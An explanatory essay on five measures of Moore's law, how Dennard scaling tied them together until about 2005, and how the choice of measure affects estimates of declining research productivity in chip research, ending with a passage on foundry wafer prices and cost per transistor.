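# Measures of semiconductor progress and the estimated returns to chip research

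## Five measures of Moore's law and the arithmetic of research productivity

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip (or integrated circuit) is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer makes many transistors at once, along with the wires between them. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who first wrote about the trend in 1965 while running research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. It describes what the industry has achieved, and the industry has sustained the trend by spending more and more on research.

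Engineers and economists also use "Moore's law" to describe the falling cost of a transistor, the rising speed of a chip, and the growth in computation per dollar and per joule of energy. For decades these trends moved roughly together, so the choice among them mattered little, but they have diverged since about 2005. The choice now affects estimates of how much progress chip research yields, because the usual method divides progress by research effort.

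### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

The first version of the law was about cost as much as size. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components (transistors, resistors, diodes or capacitors) a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each one. Every chip needs its own silicon and package, so adding components spreads that expense more thinly, and for simple circuits the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. But a more complex circuit is more likely to have a defect, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work), and past some point the loss outweighs the saving. Moore put the number of components that minimized the cost of each at 50 per circuit in 1965. Moore (1995), in *1995 SPIE Speech*, put the 1962 figure at about ten.

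The number of components at this minimum doubled every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an account of the law's origin, Moore drew his line through five points, for the years 1959 to 1964. He extended it to about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, and projected that the cost per component in 1970 would be a tenth of what it was in 1965. Together, the two 1970 figures imply that the design with the lowest cost per component would have twenty times as many components as its 1965 predecessor but cost only about twice as much to make.

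Moore's original 1965 law was about the number of components on whichever chip had the cheapest components, so a chip with more transistors at a higher cost each would not have counted as progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), whose research series later sections use, is therefore not strictly correct in calling the transistor count the original version of the law.

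Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) plotted the most complex chips available and mentioned cost only in passing, noting that it had fallen "several thousand-fold" per function. On Moore's annual-doubling curve, the component count had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers gave less of the surface to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components, and shrank the components themselves. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the best memory chips already packed their components about as tightly as the line width allowed. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

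In Moore's split, only the finer lines and the cleverness raise density, together by a factor of 3,200. Density therefore doubled every 16 or 17 months over those sixteen years, while the count doubled every 12. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, prefers density because a count also rises when a manufacturer makes a bigger chip or puts several pieces of silicon in one package.

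### Five measures and the identity that links them

Four quantities are enough to build all five measures, once the size of the chip is known:

- *d*, the number of transistors per square millimetre
- *c*, the dollars that a square millimetre of working chip costs
- *p*, the arithmetic operations per second that the chip performs for each transistor on it
- *w*, the watts that it draws for each transistor

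The standard unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per mm² | d |
| Cost per transistor | Dollars to make one working transistor | c ÷ d |
| Chip performance | Work that one chip does per second | d × chip area × p |
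| FLOP per dollar | FLOP per second for each dollar of hardware | d × p ÷ c |
| FLOP per watt | FLOP per second for each watt, equal to FLOP per joule | p ÷ w |

Written out, the two identities are:

FLOP/s per dollar = (transistors per mm²) × (FLOP/s per transistor) ÷ (dollars per mm²)

FLOP per watt = (FLOP/s per transistor) ÷ (watts per transistor)

A hypothetical chip of 100 mm² has 10 billion transistors, costs $100 to make, draws 100 watts and performs 10 trillion FLOP per second. Its density is 100 million transistors per mm², its silicon costs $1 per mm², and each transistor accounts for 1,000 FLOP per second and a hundred-millionth of a watt. The identities then give 100 billion FLOP per second per dollar, and the same per watt. If the next manufacturing process doubles the density but makes each square millimetre 60% more expensive, transistors per dollar rise by only 25%. FLOP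 per dollar also rises by 25% if the work per transistor does not change.

Different kinds of engineering affect different terms. Better lithography (the printing of circuit patterns with light) and tighter layouts raise *d*. Fewer defects and larger wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) lower *c*, while extra processing steps raise it, so a new process can improve density but worsen cost per mm². Chip architects work mostly on *p*. They can run the clock faster, so that the transistors switch more often, or use a larger share of the transistors for arithmetic. They can also use fewer bits for each number, because a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors than one for 32-bit numbers. None of these changes requires smaller transistors. Lower voltage and less current leakage reduce *w*. A slower clock also reduces *w*, but it lowers *p* too,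 so the gain in FLOP per watt is smaller than the saving in power.

*c* can mean either a manufacturer's cost per mm² or a buyer's price per mm², which differ by the seller's margin, among other things. Published figures for FLOP per dollar nearly always use prices.

### Why the measures moved together until about 2005

The identities don't require the terms to improve together. They did so for about three decades, largely because of Dennard scaling, a method for shrinking transistors. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) sets out the method for the MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all modern chips. In a MOSFET, the voltage on a gate electrode acts through a thin insulating layer to switch a current on and off. The designer chooses a scaling factor κ, divides the voltages and every length, including the insulator's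 thickness, by κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. Since voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and the small device behaves like a copy of the large one.

The current through the transistor falls by a factor of κ. So does the capacitance of the gate (the charge it takes up per volt), because its area falls by κ² while the insulator gets thinner by κ. The charge needed for one switch, capacitance times voltage, therefore falls by κ². A current smaller by κ delivers that charge in 1/κ of the time, so the transistor switches κ times faster. Its power, voltage times current, falls by κ². Its area also falls by κ², so a square millimetre holds κ² times as many transistors and gives off the same heat. Moore had noticed a version of this in 1965, when he wrote that smaller dimensions would allow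 higher speed at the same power per unit area.

Dennard and colleagues tested the scaling rules by building two transistors that differed in size by a factor of κ = 5. When they rescaled voltage and current by the same factor, the measured curves nearly coincided. They attributed part of this match to luck, because they did not know the channel length exactly and more accurate measurements showed that charge moved about 10% less freely in the smaller device.

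A typical generation of chips had κ = 1.4, which doubles density and allows a clock about 40% faster. Zhang combines this with a rule of thumb that the performance of a processor's design rises with the square root of its transistor count, so doubling the transistors adds another 41%. Together, these gains multiply performance by 1.97 (1.4 × 1.41). Performance per transistor was therefore almost constant (1.97 ÷ 2), because the faster clock made up for the diminishing return on extra transistors. If *p* in the table above is constant, *w* halves and silicon costs the same per mm², then density doubles, cost per transistor halves, and performance, FLOP per dollar and FLOP per watt all roughly double, so in this idealised generation it does not matter which measure is called Moore's law.

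The 1974 paper had already pointed out a flaw in the recipe, which is that a transistor does not switch off completely. Below the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, the current falls exponentially but never reaches zero. How steeply it falls depends on temperature, not size, so each cut in the threshold voltage multiplies the leakage. This was tolerable while leakage was a negligible part of a chip's power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, reported that it was no longer negligible at the 90-nanometre generation, where high-performance chips ran at 1 to 1.2 volts. Reducing the voltages again would have raised total power for a given performance. The gate insulator had also become so thin that current was tunnelling through it.

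The industry had never followed the recipe exactly. By the same account, voltage had fallen only with the square root of gate length over many generations, so heat per square millimetre was already rising well before 2005. Then voltage more or less stopped falling. The table compares the ideal recipe with the constant-voltage rules of the 2006 paper for a generation that divides all dimensions by 1.4.

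| Change over one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per mm² | × 1 | × 2 |
| Energy per operation | × 0.35 | × 0.7 |

No cooling system can keep up with a doubling of heat per mm² every generation, so designers largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for more cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. Dennard and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a modest further cut in voltage would allow four times as many processors on a chip over the two generations from 65 to 32 nanometres, each about 32% faster, with total power unchanged. Under the original recipe, each would have been twice as fast.

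*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that Dennard scaling was necessary, though not sufficient, for decades of Moore's law, because a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. That seems right for performance growth at the old pace but too strong for transistor density, which could keep rising after 2005 because designers held down clock speeds and left parts of the chip idle.

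### From doubling times to growth rates

Comparing measures with research effort requires yearly growth rates. A quantity that doubles every *T* years has a continuous growth rate of ln 2 ÷ *T*, or 0.693 ÷ *T*. A doubling time of two years gives 35% a year, the figure that Bloom and colleagues use for Moore's law. One year gives 69%, three years 23% and four years 17%. Some writers describe the same two-year doubling as 41% a year, which is the compounded annual increase (1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2). Continuous rates are easier to use here because they can be added and subtracted. The growth of FLOP per dollar is the growth of *d* plus the growth of *p* minus the growth of *c*.

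Research effort, *S*, is R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. It is the number of researchers the money could pay for, even if some of it goes to equipment. If spending and wages both double, effort does not change. Bloom and colleagues divide by the wage because they are testing the idea, common in models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Dividing growth by raw dollars would show falling productivity even if that idea were true, because wages rise as the economy grows.

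Research productivity is the yearly growth rate of the output measure divided by *S*. With transistor count as the output measure, it fell by a factor of about 18 between 1971 and 2014.

### The law of motion, β and r

A standard equation describes how such a decline comes about. Write *A* for the level of the output measure, whichever of the five it is:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

Here α is a constant that depends on the units. The difficulty exponent β measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. With β = 0, the thousandth doubling is as easy as the first, and with a larger β, each doubling is harder than the one before. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress, and with λ below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ = 1,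 partly because dividing by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits and partly because economists do not agree on another value. They also checked their main results with λ = 3/4. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods by researchers at Epoch AI, leaves λ free.

Two formulas do most of the work from here on. The decline factor, how many times research productivity has fallen between a first and a last date, is

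decline factor = (last effort ÷ first effort) × (first growth rate ÷ last growth rate)

If effort rises from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers while growth slows from 40% to 25% a year, research productivity falls by a factor of 10 × 1.6 = 16. If growth stayed at 40%, productivity would still fall by a factor of 10. Most of the decline in this example therefore comes from the rise in effort and would appear under any measure that grows at a constant rate.

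The returns parameter *r* is λ ÷ β. In steady growth the left side of the law of motion is constant, so the two factors on the right must offset each other: λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of *A*. Rearranged,

r = λ ÷ β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of S)

Suppose a measure grows by 24% a year while effort grows by 6%. Then *r* is 4, and each doubling of effort goes with four doublings of the measure. With λ = 1, β is 0.25. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the difficulty by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, so four doublings multiply it by 2, which the doubled effort offsets. With λ = 3/4, the same data would give a β of about 0.19, but *r* would still be 4, so steady trends determine the ratio *r* but not the individual values of λ and β.

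The decline factor and *r* can lead to quite different conclusions about the same field. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for Moore's law and above 3 for the American economy as a whole, which makes chips look like the easier case, even though they find that research productivity falls faster for Moore's law (about 7% a year) than for the economy (about 5%). Chip research lost productivity quickly because effort, and with it the technology, grew so fast. Changing the output measure also affects the two statistics differently, since a measure that had always grown half as fast would have the same decline factor but half the *r*.

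Steady growth is a strong assumption for series that have slowed. The law of motion implies that a measure's growth rate changes at a rate of λ × (growth of S) − β × (growth of A). When growth is slowing, this rate is negative, and the simple ratio of growth rates overstates *r*. If the 24% growth rate in the example above shrinks by 2% of itself each year and λ = 1, then β is (6 + 2) ÷ 24, or one third, and *r* is 3 instead of 4.

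Erdil and colleagues accept the simple ratio for rough calculations but found that it can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more. When they tested the equation on productivity in the whole American economy, they also could not reject the hypothesis that their measure of research had no effect. Any two series that rise smoothly will produce a value of *r*, so the credibility of that value depends on the evidence that the research caused the progress.

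## Research effort compared with transistor counts and industry productivity

The 18-fold fall in research productivity comes from a case study by Bloom and colleagues, who released it in a 2017 working paper and published a revised version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. The four economists thought information technology, a fast-growing sector, was one of the more likely places to find a constant number of researchers sustaining constant percentage growth.

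### How the authors count chip researchers

The research series starts from the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. The authors divide each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If wider access to college has made the average graduate less able than in 1971, this income measure rises too slowly and the estimate of research effort rises too fast. The authors got similar results when they used GDP per person instead.

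Deciding which research to count is harder. Samsung and IBM do R&D on many products besides chips, so the paper uses patents to estimate how much of each firm's spending is relevant. The broad measure, used for the baseline result, includes all R&D by specialists such as Intel but only the semiconductor share of R&D by conglomerates. The narrow measure multiplies every firm's R&D by the share of its patents that fall in the semiconductor class. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010.

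| R&D included | Decline factor, 1971–2014 | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8 | 4.8% |
| Narrow, conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11 | 5.6% |
| Broad, conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26 | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347 | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352 | 13.6% |

The half-weight rows give half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that make memory or television chips, because even their semiconductor patents may cover more than Moore's law. This correction makes the decline larger, which can only happen if these firms did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014, so that halving their weight lowers the starting point proportionally more than the end point.

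The two rows for single firms are weak evidence of how difficult chip research is. Intel was three years old in 1971, and its R&D was 0.4% of the authors' total for that year, so the factor of 347 mostly reflects the growth of one company. The choice between the narrow and broad measures matters more. The semiconductor patent class covers devices and how they are made, while most patents on processor design belong to other classes. The narrow measure is therefore probably the better match for transistor density, and the broad one for chip performance, which also depends on design.

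Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried to show that four adjustments could remove the whole decline. They started with the narrow measure, which reduces the factor from 18 to 8. They then assumed that semiconductor research now serves twice as many uses, such as solar cells and sensors, which halves the relevant effort and reduces the factor to 4. Next, they assumed that the typical chip researcher has fallen from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability because the most talented people now go into software, and that each researcher therefore has a quarter as many ideas. This reduces the factor to 1. Finally, they assumed that large old firms make research twice as hard, which reduces the factor to one half and would mean that ideas had become easier to find.

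Only the first step uses data on chip research. The third uses numbers from studies that followed mathematically gifted young people in the United States, and it partly repeats the correction for talent already made by dividing by wages. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies much less than talent. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. Their point is a fair objection to the wage adjustment, but it does not support a factor of 4 in particular.

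The last step has a different problem. If firms have become worse at turning research into products, then research productivity has fallen in the sense that "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures. Bureaucracy would then explain part of the decline, which is not a reason to subtract it. Guzey and colleagues present the exercise as hypothetical and say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. But they do show that the factor of 18 depends heavily on which research is included. The table in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", with its range from 8 to 26 across the whole industry, already suggested this.

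### A growth rate fixed at 35%

Bloom and colleagues chose the transistor count as their measure of output because they took it to be the original and most famous version of Moore's law. They also considered computing performance per watt and the cost of information technology. Because the transistor count looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, they set its growth at 35% for every year from 1971 to 2014 rather than measuring it year by year.

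When growth is treated as constant, the ratio of growth rates in the decline factor is 1, so the 18-fold rise in research effort becomes an 18-fold fall in research productivity by construction. The blog Nintil accurately describes the method as taking steady progress as given and calculating the research effort it requires.

Treating the pace as given has a good historical basis. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, Moore's prediction became a way for equipment makers, chip makers and their customers to coordinate, first informally and later formally through the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Firms knew when the next generation was due and spent what they needed to deliver it. But that means the schedule partly determined the research budget, whereas the law of motion treats research effort as the cause of progress.

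Fixing the growth rate also removes variation that could help identify the effect of research. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, a blog post that uses the same R&D data, corrects spending for inflation and finds that it rose exponentially, levelled off around 2000 and started rising again in 2010. Growth in computing power slowed a few years after the plateau began. The law of motion predicts such a slowdown when research effort stops growing. The baseline calculation holds output growth at 35%, so the plateau can only appear as a pause in the decline of research productivity. The timing isn't strong evidence that the plateau caused the slowdown, because Dennard scaling broke down in the same years, which would have slowed processor improvement at any level of spending.

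Soft Machines also objects to the transistor count as a measure of output, arguing that users want computing power and do not care how many transistors provide it. The post concludes that measuring output by computing power strengthens the case that research productivity is falling.

Still, 35% is a reasonable summary of growth in the transistor count. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the yearly increase in transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. That ratio corresponds to steady growth of 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. Growth was faster early in the period, at about 40% a year between 1973 and 1982, when their figures rise from 3,500 transistors to 134,000.

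### Whether density grew at the same rate

In the body of the working paper, Bloom and colleagues define Moore's law by the number of transistors on a processor, but the abstract of the published article refers to "the famous doubling of computer chip density". Density is the number of transistors divided by chip area, which did not stay constant.

By Moore's breakdown, larger chips contributed a factor of 20 between 1959 and 1975, or about 19% a year. Zhang says that in later decades the silicon die, the piece that holds the circuit, grew only slightly each decade or so. If area grows at a constant rate, density grows more slowly than the count, but research productivity falls by the same factor. If area growth fades, density slows less than the count does. Suppose the count grew at 35% a year throughout, while area grew at 10% a year at the start and not at all by the end. Density growth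 would have risen from 25% to 35%, and research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 18 × 25 ÷ 35, or 13. Packages that hold several dies have the opposite effect, because they raise recent counts without raising density.

The industry's 2010 roadmap update projected that after the end of 2013 the doubling time of both transistor counts and densities would lengthen to three years, as Wikipedia's *Moore's law* reported in 2012. In 2022 Zhang put the doubling time of density at more than three years. Doubling every three years corresponds to growth of 23% a year, a third less than the 35% in the baseline.

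Bloom and colleagues note that any slowdown would reinforce their finding. The adjusted factor is the baseline factor of 18 multiplied by the last doubling time and divided by the first.

| Doubling time at the start | Doubling time at the end | Decline factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (baseline) | 2 years | 18 |
| 2 years | 3 years | 27 |
| 1.7 years (processor counts, 1973–1982) | 3 years | 32 |
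| 1.4 years (density in Moore's split, 1959–1975) | 3 years | 39 |

The last two rows are rough. The 1.7 years is for counts, not density, and Moore's split covers the most complex chips of each year, not just processors. The table also assumes that the three-year pace was already in place in 2014, the last year of the research series, when the roadmap had it only starting. Even so, assuming constant growth is conservative if the concern is exaggerating the decline, because a realistic density series could well double the published factor.

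Zhang proposes a smoother slowdown, in which the logarithm of density grows in proportion to *x* ÷ ln *x*, where *x* is the number of years since 1943. On this curve, the growth rate was about 15% lower in 2014 than in 1971, which would raise the decline factor from 18 to only 21. But if density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula gives a doubling time of 2.3 years for 2022, while Zhang reports more than three. Either the recent slowdown is sharper than the formula implies, or the three-year figure overstates it.

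The names of process generations don't help decide between the two. If "10 nanometres" and "7 nanometres" were real lengths that shrank in both directions, moving from one to the other would multiply density by (10 ÷ 7)², or 2.04. The names once described the size of chip features, but manufacturers now use them as labels for successive generations, and no single dimension of the transistor matches them. Two companies can also use the same name for processes with different densities. Measuring the trend requires transistor counts and die areas, preferably for chips of the same type, since transistors are packed more tightly in memory than in logic.

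### Industry productivity as the output

Bloom and colleagues' published article adds a test in which output growth varies, replacing the transistor count with total factor productivity (TFP) in the semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011. TFP growth is the growth of an industry's output minus the growth of its labour, capital and materials, with each input weighted by its share of costs. The 2017 working paper did not have this test, but their March 2018 slides included part of it.

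The results again depend on whether the research measure is narrow or broad, and also on whether it includes equipment makers. The first two rows of the table use the same input definitions as the Moore's law calculation.

| R&D included | Moore's law, 1971–2014 | TFP, 1975–2011 | TFP decline per year, as published | TFP decline per year, from the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with equipment makers | 8 (4.8% a year) | 7 | 4.4% | 5.4% |
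| Broad, with equipment makers | 18 (6.8% a year) | 13 | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| Narrow, without equipment makers | | 5 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Broad, without equipment makers | | 11 | 5.6% | 6.7% |

Comparing decline factors would be misleading because the TFP series is seven years shorter. The published yearly rates seem to solve this. They suggest that research productivity fell slightly more slowly with TFP than with transistor counts, by 4.4% a year against 4.8% using the narrow measure and 6.1% against 6.8% using the broad one.

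However, the published TFP rates do not match the published factors. A sevenfold fall over the 36 years from 1975 to 2011 is 5.4% a year, not 4.4%, and the published rates in the other three TFP rows are also about one percentage point too low. The rates and factors in the Moore's law rows do match. Perhaps the TFP averages cover a different span of years from the factors. With the rates in the last column, the decline would be slightly faster under TFP than under Moore's law. The two output measures therefore agree to within about a percentage point a year, but it is uncertain which shows the faster decline.

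The close agreement between the two is informative because TFP growth is estimated rather than assumed. If research effort had grown evenly at its long-run average rate, it would have risen about 5.6-fold on the narrow measure and 11.6-fold on the broad one between 1975 and 2011. Research productivity fell by factors of 7 and 13, which are not much larger. This implies that TFP growth was perhaps 10% to 20% lower at the end of the period than at the start, and that the growth of research effort again accounts for most of the fall in research productivity.

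The decline is smaller without the equipment makers, so their R&D must have grown faster than that of the chip firms. Whether to include their R&D depends on how well national accounts measure improvements in equipment. When a chip maker buys a better lithography machine, the accounts should record an increase in its capital. The improvement then counts toward the equipment industry's productivity, and that industry's research should be left out of the comparison. But if statisticians miss part of the improvement, the chip industry appears to produce more from the same capital. In that case, the equipment makers' research raises the chip industry's measured TFP and should be included.

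Measuring output poses a similar but larger problem. Statisticians divide the industry's revenue by a price index that tries to hold quality constant, rather than counting chips, because a chip from 2011 is not the same product as a chip from 1975. If revenue grows by 10% in a year, inputs grow by 5%, and the index falls by 20%, measured output grows by 30% and measured TFP by 25%. If prices actually fell by 40%, TFP grew by 45%. Each percentage point of price decline that the index misses lowers measured TFP growth by one point.

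The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) includes a paper that treats the faster fall in information technology prices as a sign of faster productivity growth in the industries that make the equipment. This inference is valid only if the price data are accurate. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) cite a calculation that mismeasured terms of trade, the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports, explained about a fifth of the pickup in American TFP growth after 1995. That estimate is for the whole economy, but it gives an idea of how much apparent productivity growth can come from mismeasured prices alone.

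A constant error in the price index affects the decline factor less than it affects the level of TFP growth. If the index understated the price decline by ten percentage points every year, both the first and the last growth rates would be too low, but when growth is fast, their ratio would change only modestly. An error that appears late in the period distorts the factor more, because it looks like a technological slowdown and exaggerates the decline.

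TFP also reflects much besides research. Guzey and colleagues cite a note published with the American productivity data, which says that the figures reflect the joint effects of new technology, the level of output, managerial skill and other influences. They use the note to criticize economy-wide TFP, which fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982 while transistor counts rose 38-fold. The industry series avoids that mismatch because it covers the firms that made the chips. But a chip factory is expensive whether or not it is busy, so a slump in orders lowers measured TFP even when the technology is improving. A comparison between two years can therefore reflect the business cycle as well as the trend.

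### Transistors added or percentage growth

The most basic objection to the case study applies to both transistor count and density. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, noted that about 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips some 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling took them from 32 million to 64 million times the original density. The commentary argued that it was unsurprising for this step to take 25 times as many researchers as the first, since it added 32 million times as much density.

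Guzey and colleagues calculated research productivity on the assumption that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, not a fixed percentage. The number added per year rose 1,155,546-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity rose by a factor of 64,197. If each idea instead adds a fixed percentage, the same data imply that research productivity fell 18-fold. The transistor data fit both assumptions equally well, because a rapidly growing stream of ideas that each add a fixed number produces the same curve as a constant stream of ideas that each add a fixed percentage.

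Bloom and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that their unit was "just a convenient definition", and that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Guzey and colleagues reply that Bloom's team did not keep to this definition. The team counted years of life saved for medical research because life expectancy had risen linearly, but used percentage growth for crop yields, which had also risen linearly. An author who picks the unit in which past progress looks steady will always find that productivity fell if the number of researchers rose. This criticism is correct for the baseline chip result, where the decline factor is simply the rise in effort. It does not apply to the TFP rows, where Bloom's team estimated output growth separately.

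The reply from Bloom and colleagues, dated 8 September 2021, appears as an appendix to the critique. They repeat that ideas have no natural unit, and say they focus on exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. For their finding to be wrong, the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law would have to have been roughly the same in 1975 as in 2005, and they ask whether anyone believes it was. They also argue that fields with linear progress support their case, because if rising effort produces only linear growth, exponential growth must be harder still.

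Bloom and colleagues are right on the narrow question of whether a constant number of researchers can generate constant exponential growth, and their critics agree. Guzey and colleagues write in another appendix that the form of an idea is irrelevant to this question, which depends only on the number of researchers and the growth rate. The critics are right that this does not support the claim that ideas themselves have become scarcer, which Bloom and colleagues made in a business magazine without explaining what unit they were using.

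The way engineers improve chips gives some reason to measure progress in percentages. A new manufacturing process shrinks the whole pattern, so reducing all lengths by a factor of 1.4 doubles density whether the chip started with thousands of transistors or billions. One process generation is therefore a natural, proportional unit of progress. This does not show that each generation contains the same number of ideas, but a fixed number of added transistors has no comparable basis in the engineering.

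The law of motion also makes the same predictions whichever unit is used. With λ = 1, percentage growth per researcher is α × A^(−β). Multiplying by *A* gives the number of transistors added per researcher, α × A^(1−β). When β lies between 0 and 1, the first quantity falls as chips improve and the second rises. For the growth in transistors that Guzey and colleagues use, a β of 0.207 reproduces both the 18-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher and the rise of about 64,000-fold in transistors added per researcher. For the American economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues estimate a β above 3, research productivity falls in either unit. The dispute is therefore about what to call "harder", since a forecaster who knows β will get the same answer in either unit about how much more research the next doubling will need.

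## Cost per transistor and quality-adjusted chip prices

Transistor counts and density leave out cost and price, although Moore's original law was about the cheapest way to make a component. Three quantities can be used to include them. Manufacturing cost is what the maker spends to produce a working chip. The selling price adds the maker's margin. The quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed amount of quality, so it falls when a faster chip goes on sale at the old price. A change in margin changes both the selling price and the quality-adjusted price, even if the technology stays the same.

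An economist who infers technical progress from chip prices alone will get different rates depending on how profit margins change, even if production costs fall by the same amount. Suppose a chip costs $50 to make and sells for $100, and a new process cuts the cost to $35. If the maker keeps its margin at 50% of the price, the price falls by 30%, to $70. If competition squeezes the margin to 30%, the price falls by 50%, to $50. If the maker raises the margin to 60%, the price falls by only 12.5%, to $87.50.

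Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially, so the price falls of the 1990s overstate the fall in costs. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes that Intel began a determined campaign to raise its margins around 2010, when its rival AMD had become a much weaker competitor. Prices after 2010 therefore probably understate the fall in costs.

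### From wafer price to cost per transistor

A manufacturer pays for processing by the wafer but can sell only the chips that work:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (wafer area × yield × transistor density)

For decades, nearly all of the fall in cost per transistor came from rising density. Each process generation halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a square millimetre rose only slowly, because yields improved and the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which are cheaper per unit of area. Until 1995 a generation took about three years, which implies that cost per transistor fell by 21% a year. Generations then shortened to two years, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year. These are compound rates, as used in price studies, and the equivalent continuous rates, used in earlier sections, are 23% and 35%.

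The industry last moved to larger wafers around 2002, when the diameter went from 200 to 300 millimetres. It expected to adopt 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre generation but never did. By Intel's own index, the cost of processing a square millimetre rose 2.5-fold between its 130-nanometre generation in 2002 and its 14-nanometre generation in 2014. Transistors still became much cheaper, because each took up about a twenty-fifth of the area.

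For the newest processes, outsiders have to start from the prices charged by foundries, which make chips that other companies design. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* puts a 3-nanometre wafer at $18,000 to $20,000. The 2-nanometre price is disputed. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) cites Taiwan's Commercial Times for its figure. Four months later, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cited a report of a much smaller increase, which would mean $22,000 to $24,000. Live in the Future's online article *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* gives a density gain of 15% to 23%.

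The table applies the formula to a 20% density gain. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². The 80% yield and the 3-nanometre density of 200 million transistors per mm² are illustrative round numbers, and they don't affect the percentage changes as long as both processes have the same yield.

| | 3 nm at $20,000 | 2 nm at $22,000 | 2 nm at $24,000 | 2 nm at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
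| Price per working mm² | $0.35 | $0.39 | $0.42 | $0.53 |
| Million transistors per mm² | 200 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Price per billion transistors | $1.77 | $1.62 | $1.77 | $2.21 |
| Change from 3 nm | | −8% | 0% | +25% |

Whether 2-nanometre transistors cost more or less than their predecessors therefore depends on which press report is right and on yield. If only 70% of the 2-nanometre chips worked, transistors from the $30,000 wafer would cost 43% more, rather than 25% more. Sims cites a reported yield of 90% in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, but that figure is for memory circuits, and a large processor is more likely to contain a defect.

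These are all prices that TSMC's customers pay, not TSMC's costs. A foundry that raised its gross margin from 50% to 60% of the price would charge 25% more for a wafer that cost the same to make.

### Whether the cost stopped falling at 28 nanometres

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, head of the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued that cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC put into mass production around 2012. Milind Shah of Google supported this claim at an industry conference in 2023 with a chart showing that the usual 30% drop per generation had ended at 28 nanometres and that the cost had been flat since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that the chart shows a rise in the cost of 100 million gates since 2012, while PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* describes the cost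 as about the same, with 5 and 3 nanometres slightly more expensive.

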